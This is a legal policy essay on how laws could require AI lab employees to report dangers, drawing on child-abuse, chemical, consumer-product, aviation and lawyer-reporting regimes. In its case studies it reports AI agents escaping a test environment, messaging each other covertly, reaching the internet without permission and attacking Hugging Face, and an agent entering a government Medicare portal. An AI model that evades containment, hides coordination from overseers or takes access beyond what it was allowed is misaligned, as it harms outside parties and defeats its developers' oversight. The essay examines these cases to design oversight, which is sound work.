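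In *State v. Grover* (1989), the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a school principal accused of not reporting suspected abuse by a teacher. The Minnesota law applied to a professional who "knows or has reason to believe" that somebody is abusing a child, so the state could convict him even if he had not believed the allegations. He also argued that the duty unlawfully compelled him to speak. The court rejected this argument because the duty required him to hand over information, much as tax law does, rather than express an ideological view. A court could apply the same reasoning to a law requiring AI lab employees to report a model's test score.

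A Missouri judge accepted a vagueness challenge from a nurse accused of not reporting bruises on a two-year-old boy who later died, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in *State v. Brown* (2004). No appellate court appears to have struck down one of these triggers as too vague.

Courts have been more willing to limit the situations in which a person must report. In *State v. James-Buhl* (2018), Washington prosecutors charged a schoolteacher with failing to report that her husband had abused her daughters. The Washington Supreme Court held that the duty did not cover her, because what she knew had nothing to do with her work as a teacher. California's statute avoids this dispute by applying only to what people learn in their professional capacity or within the scope of their employment. An AI law would need a similar limit if legislators did not want to require an engineer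 to report what her husband, who works on another team, tells her at home.

These decisions can be reconciled with *Colautti*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a duty that depended on a doctor's estimate of viability. The doctor risked prison for an honest mistake, whereas a teacher who suspects abuse only has to let somebody else investigate, and she is protected if she is wrong. A low threshold can therefore make a duty easier to obey, since a teacher can report whenever she is in doubt, but it also leads to a large number of unfounded reports.

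Reporters can disagree about what the words require even when courts have approved them. Levi and Brown (2005), in *Reasonable Suspicion*, asked more than 1,200 paediatricians in Pennsylvania how likely abuse would have to be before their suspicion was reasonable. About a third chose a probability between 10 and 35 per cent, while 15 per cent said that it had to be at least 75 per cent. Two doctors who both put the chance of abuse at 50 per cent could therefore disagree about whether they had to report it.

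The tester would face this problem and a worse one, because her colleagues might not agree on the probability either. Paediatricians learn which fractures rarely happen by accident, so a prosecutor can call a paediatrician to testify about what an X-ray should have suggested. But AI experts would often give a court conflicting evidence about what a test result should have suggested.

### Recognising a dangerous chemical

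Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act is closer to the tester's situation, because it covers research results found before anyone is hurt. A toxicologist who finds that a solvent causes tumours in rats does not know how many people will breathe it or whether it will affect them the same way. Similarly, the tester knows what her model did in a test, but not who will use it or how.

Congress passed the Act in 1976 without defining "substantial risk". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defined it in guidance issued in 1978 and revised in 2003. A risk is substantial if it is of considerable concern because of the seriousness of the effect and the fact or probability of its occurrence. For effects as grave as cancer or birth defects, the EPA needs little evidence of exposure, and the chemical's presence on the market can be enough. For many other effects, the company has to consider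 more carefully how likely people or wildlife are to be exposed.

This treatment of grave effects partly solves the problem that the Supreme Court identified in *Johnson*, where judges had to estimate a risk and then guess how much risk was enough. A toxicologist with evidence that a chemical on the market causes cancer doesn't have to estimate exposure. An AI regulator could similarly name a few especially grave abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent, and require a report of any test that shows one. The tester would not have to predict whether anyone would misuse the model.

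Under the guidance, even unfinished research can "reasonably support" a conclusion without proving it, so a company cannot delay reporting a worrying study until another one confirms it.

The Act's wording covers "any person who manufactures, processes, or distributes in commerce" a chemical, which most naturally describes a business. The EPA interprets it more broadly in its guidance, extending the duty to officers and employees who are capable of appreciating the significance of the information. This would include a toxicologist, but probably not an assistant who feeds the lab animals.

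A company can relieve individual employees of having to report directly to the EPA if it sets up an internal procedure, publicises it and actually follows it. The procedure must meet four conditions:

- It specifies what information employees must submit.
- It explains how to prepare a submission and names the official who receives it.
- It notes the federal penalties for failing to report.
- It provides for telling the employee promptly what the company did with her submission. If the company did not send it to the EPA, it must inform her of her right to do so herself, with legal protection from retaliation.

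Officers who are responsible for the company's reporting remain personally liable.

Under such a procedure, the AI tester could fulfil her duty by giving her result to the named official. She would not have to second-guess the company's lawyers or find an independent one within 72 hours, and there would be a record of who had received the result and when. If her managers decided not to pass it on, she could go to the regulator but would not have to. The procedure solves much of the fairness problem, but it gives up the guarantee that the state will learn of a concealed result, unless the threat of personal liability persuades the officers to report it.

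The history of section 8(e) suggests that companies often failed to report and that some were confused. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced and capped penalties to companies that searched their files for studies they should have submitted, and they turned in more than 10,000. That year the EPA also suspended parts of its guidance on environmental contamination after companies raised questions about what it covered, and it did not finish the replacement until 2003. It took a quarter of a century to settle part of what "substantial risk" meant, even with an established science and a specialist regulator.

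The best-known dispute concerned PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. In 2004 the EPA accused the company of withholding several pieces of information, including evidence from 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. DuPont denied that it had to report this. It is debatable whether finding a chemical in a baby's blood "reasonably supports" the conclusion that the chemical is dangerous, and no court ruled on the question because DuPont settled in 2005 without admitting liability. The company agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects.

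The EPA does not appear to have penalised any ordinary employee for failing to report under section 8(e). If it tried, the employee could argue that the Act covers only businesses and that the EPA had no power to extend it by guidance. She might well win, because federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Legislators who want to require AI testers to report should therefore put that duty in the statute itself.

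### From a defect to a prison sentence

Congress used nearly the same language for consumer products. A company must report immediately to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product contains a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death (Mondaq, *Criminal Sentencing In Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences*, 2026).

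The CPSC's regulations settle several questions about timing that California's SB 53 leaves open. "Immediately" means within 24 hours, though a company that is unsure whether its information is reportable may normally take up to ten working days to investigate. The CPSC treats a company as having the information once it reaches an employee who can reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance, and then normally allows five days for it to reach the chief executive or the official in charge of reporting.

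Courts have not let companies delay reporting by claiming uncertainty. The defendant in *United States v. Mirama Enterprises* (2004) sold juicers that broke apart while running and threw pieces of plastic and metal across people's kitchens. More than 20 customers had complained before the company told the CPSC. A federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 penalty because the complaints alone reasonably supported the conclusion that the juicers might be defective, and the company did not have to know that they were before its duty to report began.

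*United States v. Spectrum Brands* (2019) involved coffee pots whose handles came off, spilling hot coffee on their owners. The company waited about three years to report the problem and later argued that the government had sued too late. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the violation continued until the CPSC had been adequately informed. If courts read an AI duty the same way, a tester who missed her 72-hour deadline would remain in breach until she reported. Legislators could encourage her to come forward by reducing the penalty for a late report.

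Mirama and Spectrum Brands were companies facing civil penalties. The Act treats individuals more leniently. According to *Statement of Commissioner Peter A Feldman on Guilty Verdicts Against Gree Executives*, the CPSC can seek civil penalties when a firm knowingly fails to report, and if the conduct is wilful, the firm and its individual directors, officers and agents can face criminal penalties. For civil penalties, the Act defines "knowingly" broadly, to include what a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have known.

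Under the US CPSA, individuals commit a crime only if they "knowingly and willfully" authorise, order or perform the violation (quoted in Jones Day's *Landmark Enforcement Under US CPSA Leads to Sentencing of Corporate Executives*, 2025). An engineer who knew about a defect but had no part in the decision to hide it has probably done none of these things. Individual liability existed in a weaker form before 2008, although The D&O Diary traces it to an amendment that year. Before the amendment, prosecutors also had to show that the person knew the CPSC had already notified the company of a violation, a condition Congress then removed.

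The first prison sentences under these provisions came in the case of Charley Loh and Simon Chu. They were part-owners of Gree USA, which imported dehumidifiers from China. Loh was its chief executive and Chu its chief administrative officer. According to the timeline in Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025), they received a customer's video of a fire in July 2012, and a test of the plastic followed in August.

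The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) describes in detail what the men knew. By July 2012, Loh had warned that the machines should be recalled. He and Chu sent the CPSC's Recall Handbook to other company officers and discussed the civil and criminal liability they could face for withholding information. In September, they met with representatives of the Chinese manufacturer, confirmed the defects, and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months.

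Over the next six months, more customers and insurers reported fires, an outside laboratory found serious hazards, and the executives' lawyer warned them they had to report. They kept selling the machines with false safety certifications. They finally reported in March and April 2013, but their first report to the CPSC mentioned none of the defects they had long known about.

A jury convicted both men in November 2023 of conspiring to defraud the United States and of failing to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud. In June 2025 the judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Courthouse News reported that she rejected both the prosecutors' request for up to ten years and the defence's request for probation, and said the men had put their financial well-being above consumer safety. A defence lawyer complained of a two-tiered justice system in which the Chinese parent company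 received a deferred prosecution agreement while two American executives went to prison. Both men appealed their convictions and sentences, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). No ruling on the appeals appears to have been published by early December 2026.

If the convictions stand, they will be good evidence that prosecutors can enforce a broad trigger when they can also prove scienter. They offer little guidance on borderline cases, because Loh and Chu could not plausibly claim to have misjudged what counts as a "substantial" hazard after circulating the regulator's handbook, discussing their criminal liability and ignoring their lawyer.

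Such evidence seems to be rare. Congress passed the Act in 1972, and prosecutors did not charge an individual with failing to report until 2019. Companies have seldom faced criminal charges either. Royal Sovereign, which sold air conditioners linked to more than 40 fires and a death, was only the second company to reach a criminal resolution under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Air Conditioner Recall Leads to Second-Ever Corporate Criminal CPSA Resolution* (2025). It had told the CPSC that it knew of two fires when it allegedly knew of at least 16. Mondaq argues that this false statement enabled prosecutors to bring criminal charges. In April 2026 a court fined the company $8 million, on top of a civil penalty of about $16 million.

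The Gree executives and Royal Sovereign had all failed to report in time and misled the regulator. Under an AI law with a similar standard of wilfulness, the managers who left the tester's result out of the published summary would be more obvious targets than the tester who said nothing about it.

### Listing the events in advance

European aviation law leaves much less to individual judgement than SB 53 does. Under Article 4 of Regulation 376/2014, the people who must report include pilots in command, air traffic controllers, those who design, build or maintain aircraft, and ground staff who fuel, load, tow or de-ice them. A worker can check whether she has a duty by looking for her job on the list. Under SB 53, a security engineer has to work out whether she is "responsible" for a certain kind of risk.

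The events are on a second list, in Implementing Regulation 2015/1018. Its annexes cover flying, technical faults and maintenance, air navigation, airports and ground services, and smaller aircraft. A pilot must report, for example, a bird strike, running off the runway, or unintentionally straying more than 300 feet from the intended altitude. She does not have to work out how close the aircraft came to crashing. She must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, normally through her employer's system. The employer then has up to 72 hours to tell the authority.

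Because the list is in a separate regulation, the European Commission can amend it without reopening the main law. Some entries are still matters of degree, such as fatigue that could affect a crew's ability to fly safely. Employers and national authorities must also run voluntary reporting systems for anything not on the list. A mechanic who notices a new, unlisted kind of fault may report it, but she does not break the law if she fails to see its importance.

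Many of the listed events are mistakes by the person who has to report them. A controller who sends two aircraft onto the same runway must in effect report herself, so the Regulation gives her some protection. Her employer may not penalise her because of the report, and the state should not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach of the law that it learned about only from the report. An organisation may not penalise its contractors for reporting either. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law can still apply. The protection also does not excuse someone who fails to report.

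There is no leading court case on the trigger, perhaps because there is little to argue about. The best-known decision under the Regulation, *RTL Nederland* (2024), is about secrecy. Dutch journalists had sought information about the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Regulation's confidentiality rules cover any information that national authorities hold about a safety occurrence, and that the media have no right of access to it. Pilots and controllers may report more frankly as a result, but outsiders cannot easily check what the authorities do with their reports.

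An AI company's staff could follow a list of this kind for many events. An engineer can recognise that somebody has copied a model's weights without permission, or that a model has switched off its own monitoring, without forming a view about the future of AI. Test results are harder to list. The altitude rule works because every aircraft has an altimeter and 300 feet means the same thing in all of them. If a list required testers to report any model that scored above 60 per cent on a test of hacking skills, the number would mean little once the company changed the test, and the company could set the test's difficulty with the threshold in mind.

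### What AI development has and lacks

The child abuse reporting laws rely heavily on professional training to establish what a reasonable person in the reporter's position would suspect. AI testers have no licence or common syllabus, and they come from fields as different as computer security, biology and psychology. They would agree about the clearest results, but if a result were ambiguous, a court deciding what a reasonable tester would have suspected would have little to rely on except the opinions of each side's hired experts.

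AI lab employees also have few past reports to learn from. A lawyer advising a chemical company can compare a new study with decades of earlier submissions and the EPA's responses, but frontier AI companies in California have had to report incidents only since January 2026. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report on these incidents from 2027, but the information must be anonymised and aggregated, so the report may omit details that would help an employee compare her own case. The Office could instead publish invented examples, without waiting for real incidents.

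SB 53 already contains a short list of events, similar to the aviation list but much cruder. Its four kinds of incident mostly require death, injury or some other serious harm, whereas a pilot must report a bird strike even if everyone lands safely. The aviation list also draws on long experience with accidents and near misses. An AI list would be incomplete for years and need frequent changes, so it would make sense to let a regulator update it, as the European Commission can for aviation. The legislature itself should still define the general kind of event and the penalty, particularly in a country like Germany, where an agency can't decide on its own what the state may punish.

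AI testing has a weaker scientific basis than chemical testing. Toxicologists in different countries follow standard methods for testing whether a substance causes cancer, so a regulator can interpret results from an unfamiliar laboratory. AI companies largely design their own tests. The EPA's shortcut for grave effects would work when a result plainly shows that a model has a gravely dangerous ability, but not when testers disagree about whether it has that ability. Shared tests could reduce such disagreement over time.

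Other features of these laws do not depend on how mature a field is. California could adopt the CPSC's rules about when a company has information, or the EPA's conditions for an internal procedure, as soon as it had an agency to administer them. Legislators could include a scienter requirement in the first draft of a law, and AI companies may well produce the kind of evidence that convicted Loh and Chu, since their staff work and talk so much in writing. A state could enact immunity for mistaken reports just as easily, although federal trade secret law would limit the protection it could offer.

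A low threshold such as reasonable suspicion also depends on someone being able to investigate the report. A teacher can pass on a suspicion because social workers or the police can visit the family and find out whether it is true. A state office would need staff who could rerun the tester's test to check her result, and the power to make the company give them access to the model.

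## Testing possible triggers on AI incidents

Even an office with the power to check every report would depend on employees knowing what to send it, and the wording of the trigger affects how easily they can tell. Four possible wordings would require an employee to report:

- A: an unsafe practice at her company.
- B: a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.
- C: a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it.
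- D: any event on a fixed list. As an illustration, suppose the list has four entries: a model acts on an outside computer system without the owner's permission; somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights; the company skips a safety test that its published framework requires; or the company makes a false statement to a regulator.

For a fair comparison, the rest of the hypothetical law is the same for each trigger. It requires an employee to inform a state AI safety office within 72 hours of having reasonable cause to believe that the trigger applies.

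Wording A is the simplest and the vaguest, because it does not specify how unsafe a practice must be, or for whom. A similar phrase works in American banking law, where regulators can act against a bank for an "unsafe or unsound practice". Courts have generally taken this to mean conduct that departs from accepted standards of prudent banking and creates an abnormal risk of loss. But bankers and their examiners have a long record of what prudent banks do, while AI developers still disagree about basic questions, such as when to test a model with its safeguards switched off. Such testing shows what the model can really do, but it also makes an accident more dangerous.

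### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

The leading case on wording B is that of Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief who lost her job after warning about staff shortages.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, first rejected her claim on the grounds that she was disagreeing with a policy about which reasonable people could differ. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that this was the wrong test. The judges accepted that any decision about police budgets balances risks, but an employee who criticises such a decision may also be revealing a danger it creates. This matters for AI companies because a manager can describe almost any release as a balance of risks and benefits.

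The likelihood and timing of the harm determine whether a danger is specific, and its consequences determine whether it is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify, and near-term harm counts for much more than distant harm.

The court used an example from a 1978 Senate report. A nuclear engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate has disclosed such a danger, but an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) employee who complains that the agency is not doing enough for the environment has not. By analogy, a warning that a particular AI model can switch off its own monitoring might qualify, but a complaint that an AI company is moving too fast would not.

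The case returned to the Federal Circuit two years later, and in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) the court applied these factors to what Chambers had said. She had told The Washington Post that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. This statement qualified because it named a serious harm and its cause, and the harm had already happened. Her remark that she had asked for another $8 million did not qualify because it described no danger by itself.

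Employees do not always have to wait for harm before reporting a danger. The court cited an earlier case in which the Board protected a designer of soldiers' body armour who had warned that real landmines were much more powerful than he had been instructed to assume. A tester is in a similar position if she finds that a model's safeguards stop her company's mock attacks but would not stop real ones.

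The factors did not produce quick or consistent answers. An administrative judge and the Merit Systems Protection Board initially found that none of Chambers's statements qualified. When the Board reconsidered, its chairman thought that several did, but its vice chairman thought that none did. Chambers lost her job in July 2004, and the Board did not order the agency to cancel her removal until 2011.

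Suppose B had been a duty to report, and a deputy who knew about the accidents had said nothing. Federal law protects an employee who speaks up if a disinterested observer with the same facts *could* reasonably conclude that there was a danger. This test favors whistleblowers, but if it also triggered a duty, the deputy would break the law by staying silent whenever one reasonable observer could see a danger, even if another would not. A duty based on B should therefore apply only when any reasonable observer *would* see the danger.

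### What employees knew in three cases

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models' agents got out of their isolated test environment, broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the relevant dates, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what happened on 27 June:

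- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- 5 July: after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident and fixed some of the weaknesses. The leaders of this response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, and testing resumed.
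- 11 to 13 July: the agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the attack on 16 July.
- 20 July: OpenAI's staff, who had been investigating an alert from the day before, connected their own agents to the attack. The next day, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role.

The Australian incident happened earlier but became public later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

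OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the incident later that month.

Suppose a biologist at an AI company is studying a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. The biologist recruits 40 volunteers with no scientific training and asks each to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Half use an unreleased model and half use only a search engine. An expert judges that six of the 20 plans written with the model could work, compared with one of the other 20. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

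A colleague of the biologist objects that writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. Their managers have hidden nothing and skipped no tests, and intend to release the model in three weeks with filters that should block such requests.

The table shows when each wording would have required an employee to report.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Biological-weapons test |
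|---|---|---|---|
| What an employee knew | Late May: agents were evading restrictions. 20 July: they had attacked another company | By 12 August: an agent had entered a government portal | On the day of the test: the model may help novices plan a biological attack |
| A: unsafe practice | Arguably from late May | Arguably by 12 August | Unclear, because a test result is not a practice |
| B: substantial and specific danger | Doubtful in late May, arguable on 20 July | Probably never | Unclear, because the harm is grave but its likelihood is unknown |
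| C: catastrophic risk | Unclear even on 20 July | Probably never | Unclear, because the law sets no minimum probability |
| D: listed event | 20 July | By 12 August | Never |

### Why the answers differ

The team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May could have warned the state more than six weeks before the break-in. Under wording A, a team member would have had to decide whether continuing was unsafe. The on-call staff who considered a similar question on 27 June concluded that the evaluation could continue. Their decision turned out to be wrong, but it may have been reasonable at the time.

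A court might find it hard to ignore the outcome. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the state's Attorney General called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. The suit accuses the company of public nuisance and unfair competition, so it will not settle what any employee should have done. But if an employee faced a similar accusation, a judge or jury would also know the outcome, and the warning signs would look clearer than they had in May.

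Wording B would probably not have applied in May, because nobody could yet name a likely victim or harm. By 20 July the harm was certain and the victim was known, much like the parkway accidents. But stealing data from a technology company does not obviously endanger public health or safety. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act also covers dangers to national security, which might make a report easier to justify.

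An employee on 20 July knew that models had escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Under C, she would still have had to judge whether the same models might someday do enough harm to meet SB 53's threshold. OpenAI later called the break-in a "warning shot", which suggests they might, but an attack on another company can be foreseeable without a catastrophe being foreseeable.

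Under wording D, the duty would clearly have begun on 20 July, when staff knew that their agents had attacked Hugging Face. The report would have been due on 23 July, after OpenAI had already announced its role. D would not have applied in late May, because reaching the internet is different from tampering with somebody else's computer. To apply then, the list would need another entry for a model that evades restrictions on its internet access or its contact with other agents. The state could then have received a report well before the attack.

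Another advantage of reporting events is that no single employee has to know everything that happened. The team in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders of the response in July each seem to have known different things. Perhaps none of them alone had reasonable cause to believe there was a serious danger, although together they did. Each could still have reported the event they saw.

In the Medicare case, the public accounts do not suggest that anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach in June, so no wording could have produced a report then. Under D, an employee who learned of it by 12 August would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before Services Australia received its email. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Reasonable cause to believe does not require certainty,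 so the employee could not have waited for the investigation to finish. Even if the law had allowed ten working days to investigate, as American consumer product regulations normally do, that period would have ended on 26 August.

The Medicare case also shows how hard it is to judge whether a danger is "substantial". Australian officials initially rated the incident "low impact", but Albanese later said he had conveyed his country's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman. The officials were probably assessing the effect on the agency's systems, while Albanese was also angry about the delay. An OpenAI employee applying B in August would have had to decide which kind of seriousness mattered.

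The biologist's result is the hardest case for all four wordings, and it may reveal the gravest danger. A does not clearly apply, because the result describes the model rather than anything the company did. Releasing the model might be an unsafe practice, depending on how well the filters work. Under B, she could compare herself to the nuclear engineer, because the consequences could hardly be worse and the release is only weeks away. Her employer would reply that an attack requires improbable conditions: somebody must want to carry it out, get past the filters and succeed in a laboratory.

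Under D, she has no duty, because no listed event has happened. The tester from earlier sections would have no duty either, unless her managers also told a regulator something false about her result.

### A small chance of a large disaster

SB 53 comes closest to defining danger in numbers. It sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the text that FindLaw reproduces gives no percentage for how likely that harm must be, requiring only a "foreseeable and material" risk.

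Suppose one model has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to an attack that kills 5,000 people. Another has a 60 per cent chance of contributing to an attack that kills 40, with no other serious injuries and little damage to property. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths from each:

- 0.01 × 5,000 = 50
- 0.60 × 40 = 24

The second risk would not be catastrophic under SB 53 even if it were certain. The first is large enough, but a court would have to decide whether a 1 per cent chance is "material". If "material" meant more likely than not, the first risk would not count. If it meant any chance at all, an employee would have to report a 0.01 per cent chance of 5,000 deaths, where the expected number of deaths is 0.5, but not the certain deaths of 40 people.

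A court might choose something in between. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Under that test, a 1 per cent chance of 5,000 deaths would probably be material, but an employee could not be sure that a court would apply it outside securities law.

Under wording B, a 60 per cent chance of 40 deaths in the near future is clearly a substantial and specific danger, but a court might dismiss a 1 per cent chance as improbable. An employee who knew of both risks might therefore have to report only the 60 per cent risk under B and only the 1 per cent risk under C.

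If the legislature wrote a minimum probability into the law, such as 1 per cent, employees would have no reliable way to calculate whether a risk met it. Suppose the biologist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a would-be attacker gets past her model's filters, a 20 per cent chance that the attacker can then make the virus, and a 50 per cent chance that releasing it kills 5,000 people. These multiply to 1 per cent, so she must report. Her colleague's estimates are 5, 10 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 0.1 per cent. Each of his estimates is half of hers or slightly less, but his result is ten times smaller, and neither can prove the other wrong.

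At the other extreme, the U.S. Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of security lapses even when any harm would be very unlikely and minor. That trigger works well for protecting employees who choose to report, but if it created a duty to report, an engineer could break the law by not reporting a colleague's weak password.

### Ways to repair a vague trigger

Legislators have several ways to make a trigger clearer or to reduce the unfairness of a vague one. They work best in combination.

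A definition helps only if its terms are easier to apply than the phrase it replaces. SB 53 replaces "catastrophic" with a number of casualties, but relies on "material" and "meaningful human oversight". Defining a grave danger by what a model can do would be more useful, much as the EPA treats evidence of cancer. The law could require a report when a model substantially improves novices' ability to plan a biological attack in a test that a regulator has approved. The biologist would still need to know whether her gap of six to one was large enough, but a regulator could settle that in advance, for example by requiring a certain number of volunteers and a minimum difference between the groups.

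Lists of reportable incidents go further and remove most of the judgement, and their main weakness is that they miss new dangers. The list in SB 53, which became law in 2025, does not mention agents that start exchanging messages when they should be working alone. Few drafters would have thought to include this, yet it was one of the first visible signs of trouble at OpenAI. A legislature could add it now, but the next incident may begin with a different sign.

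A catch-all entry, such as "any other event of similar seriousness", would cover new dangers but make the duty vague again. In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court struck down a catch-all of this kind at the end of a list of crimes. It would be better to make reports of unlisted dangers voluntary and protect the people who make them, as European aviation law does. The state would sometimes miss a warning that nobody chose to give, but it would not punish anyone for failing to recognise a new danger.

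Companies can also adapt to a list of triggers. If employees must report a skipped test only when the company's framework requires that test, the company can remove the test from its framework. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a minimum set of tests.

A long list of reportable events produces many reports. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to the timeline in Information Age. If one run in a million contained a listed event, a billion runs would generate 1,000 reports. A state office could accept the minor ones in a monthly batch so that its staff could investigate a break-in immediately.

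A scienter requirement that limited punishment to people who knew of a serious danger would probably spare the on-call staff of 27 June, who thought testing could safely continue. That would be fair to them, but the law would then not have required the report that might have prevented the attack. Under D, the law could instead require proof that an employee knew a listed event had happened and deliberately did not report it. Prosecutors could often prove this from her messages or the company's logs, without showing what she believed about the future of AI.

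Employees could usually rely on agency guidance, such as hypothetical examples from the AI safety office, even if the guidance later proved wrong. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company accused of polluting a river must be allowed to show that official regulations had misled it about what was legal. But guidance cannot give fair notice to someone who had to decide before it was published, so the office would need to publish its first examples before the duty took effect.

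An advance ruling answers a question about one case. The U.S. Department of Justice offers something similar to companies worried about breaking the law against bribing foreign officials. A company can describe a planned transaction, and the Department normally replies within 30 days. If it approves, it presumes the transaction is legal.

Thirty days is too long to wait for a ruling when an employee has 72 hours to report, although the law could pause the deadline while she waits. A more basic problem is that she has to describe her result to ask whether she must report it. That description gives the state most of the information it wanted, so a formal ruling adds little. The law should treat a good faith question as a report.

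A safe harbour would help the employee most, because she would know what to do when she is unsure. For example, the law could let her meet her duty by sending a short factual account to the state or a designated official at her company within 72 hours. If the case later reached court, the court would not need to decide whether the danger had been serious enough to report.

If OpenAI had used such a procedure, the accounts from late May and 27 June could have reached the same official before the break-in. The official might have seen a connection that the leaders of the July response missed, or might have made the same mistake as the on-call staff.

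The law would also have to avoid pointless duplicate reports, since dozens of employees may know about a major incident. LawAI notes that SB 53 already gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, because employees who do not know may report it again. A safe harbour could end an employee's duty to report once she receives written confirmation that the company has reported the incident, unless she knows that the company's report is false.

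A safe harbour may lead cautious employees to report trivial events to protect themselves, and an official who receives hundreds of reports may overlook the important one. If the official works for the company, the state may never see the biologist's result. Legislators could require the company to forward any report about a short list of dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons, even if its managers don't find the result alarming.

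## Duties to report dangers at another organisation

An official inside a company can collect employees' reports about that company, but AI researchers also learn of dangers at other organisations. Suppose the tester resigns and joins a rival lab, and her former managers still have not published her result. No frontier AI law would punish her for keeping quiet. A law that required individuals to report dangers would have to settle whether she still had that duty after changing jobs, and whether it also applied to new colleagues who knew of the result only from her.

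### How staff learn about dangers elsewhere

AI researchers can change employers easily in California, which refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. When the tester moves to a rival lab, she knows first-hand that her old lab's summary left out the test result, because she saw both. But her old colleagues may since have repaired the safeguards or told the state about the problem, and she has no way to check. A law could fairly require her to report a past event, such as the omission, but it would be unfair to punish her for not reporting that the model is dangerous now, because she can only suspect that.

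Joint testing produces evidence nearly as good. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic's researchers found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, would often help with simulated misuse, including planning terrorist attacks. The researchers had run the tests themselves and could reread the transcripts. However, both companies had relaxed some external safeguards for the exercise, so the results did not show how often an ordinary user would get such help. The researchers had reasonable cause to believe that the models would help an attacker, but not necessarily that the products were dangerous.

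Several labs may also use the same contractor to test models, label data or supply computing power. The contractor's staff see events first-hand, sometimes at more than one lab. A lab employee who hears about those events from a contractor has a weaker basis for believing they happened, unless the contractor shows her a log or a written report, which is the kind of evidence an investigator would look for.

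Rumour is the least reliable source. If somebody says at a party that a competitor's model escaped last week, the listeners can't check it. If they hear it again from three other people, all three may have got it from the same guest. A rumour can justify a suspicion, so a law that required people to report suspicions about other companies would make every listener report the same conversation.

A trigger that covers other organisations should therefore require more than reasonable cause to believe. Legislators could limit it to events that a person witnessed or saw recorded in a log, test result or similar document. The tester's new colleagues would then have no duty to report what she told them over lunch.

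### Lawyers who must report other lawyers

American lawyers have long had a duty to report certain misconduct by other lawyers, including those who work for a different firm or represent the opposing side. Rule 8.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, applies to a lawyer who "knows" that another lawyer has broken the rules of the profession. She must tell the disciplinary authority if the violation raises a substantial question about the other lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise.

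"Knows" means actual knowledge, although a court may infer it from the circumstances. According to the Association's official comment on the rule, the duty covers only serious misconduct because many jurisdictions once required lawyers to report every violation, and this "proved to be unenforceable". If failing to report any violation is itself a violation, too many lawyers will break the rules for any disciplinary body to pursue them all. A law that required AI employees to report every unsafe practice in the industry would probably fail for the same reason, even if the courts upheld it.

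The best-known case is *In re Himmel* (1988). Tammy Forsberg's lawyer, John Casey, settled her motorcycle accident claim for $35,000 and kept her $23,233 share. She hired another lawyer, James Himmel, to recover it. Himmel negotiated an agreement in which Casey would pay her $75,000 and she would not pursue criminal or disciplinary charges. Himmel did not report Casey, because Forsberg had told him not to.

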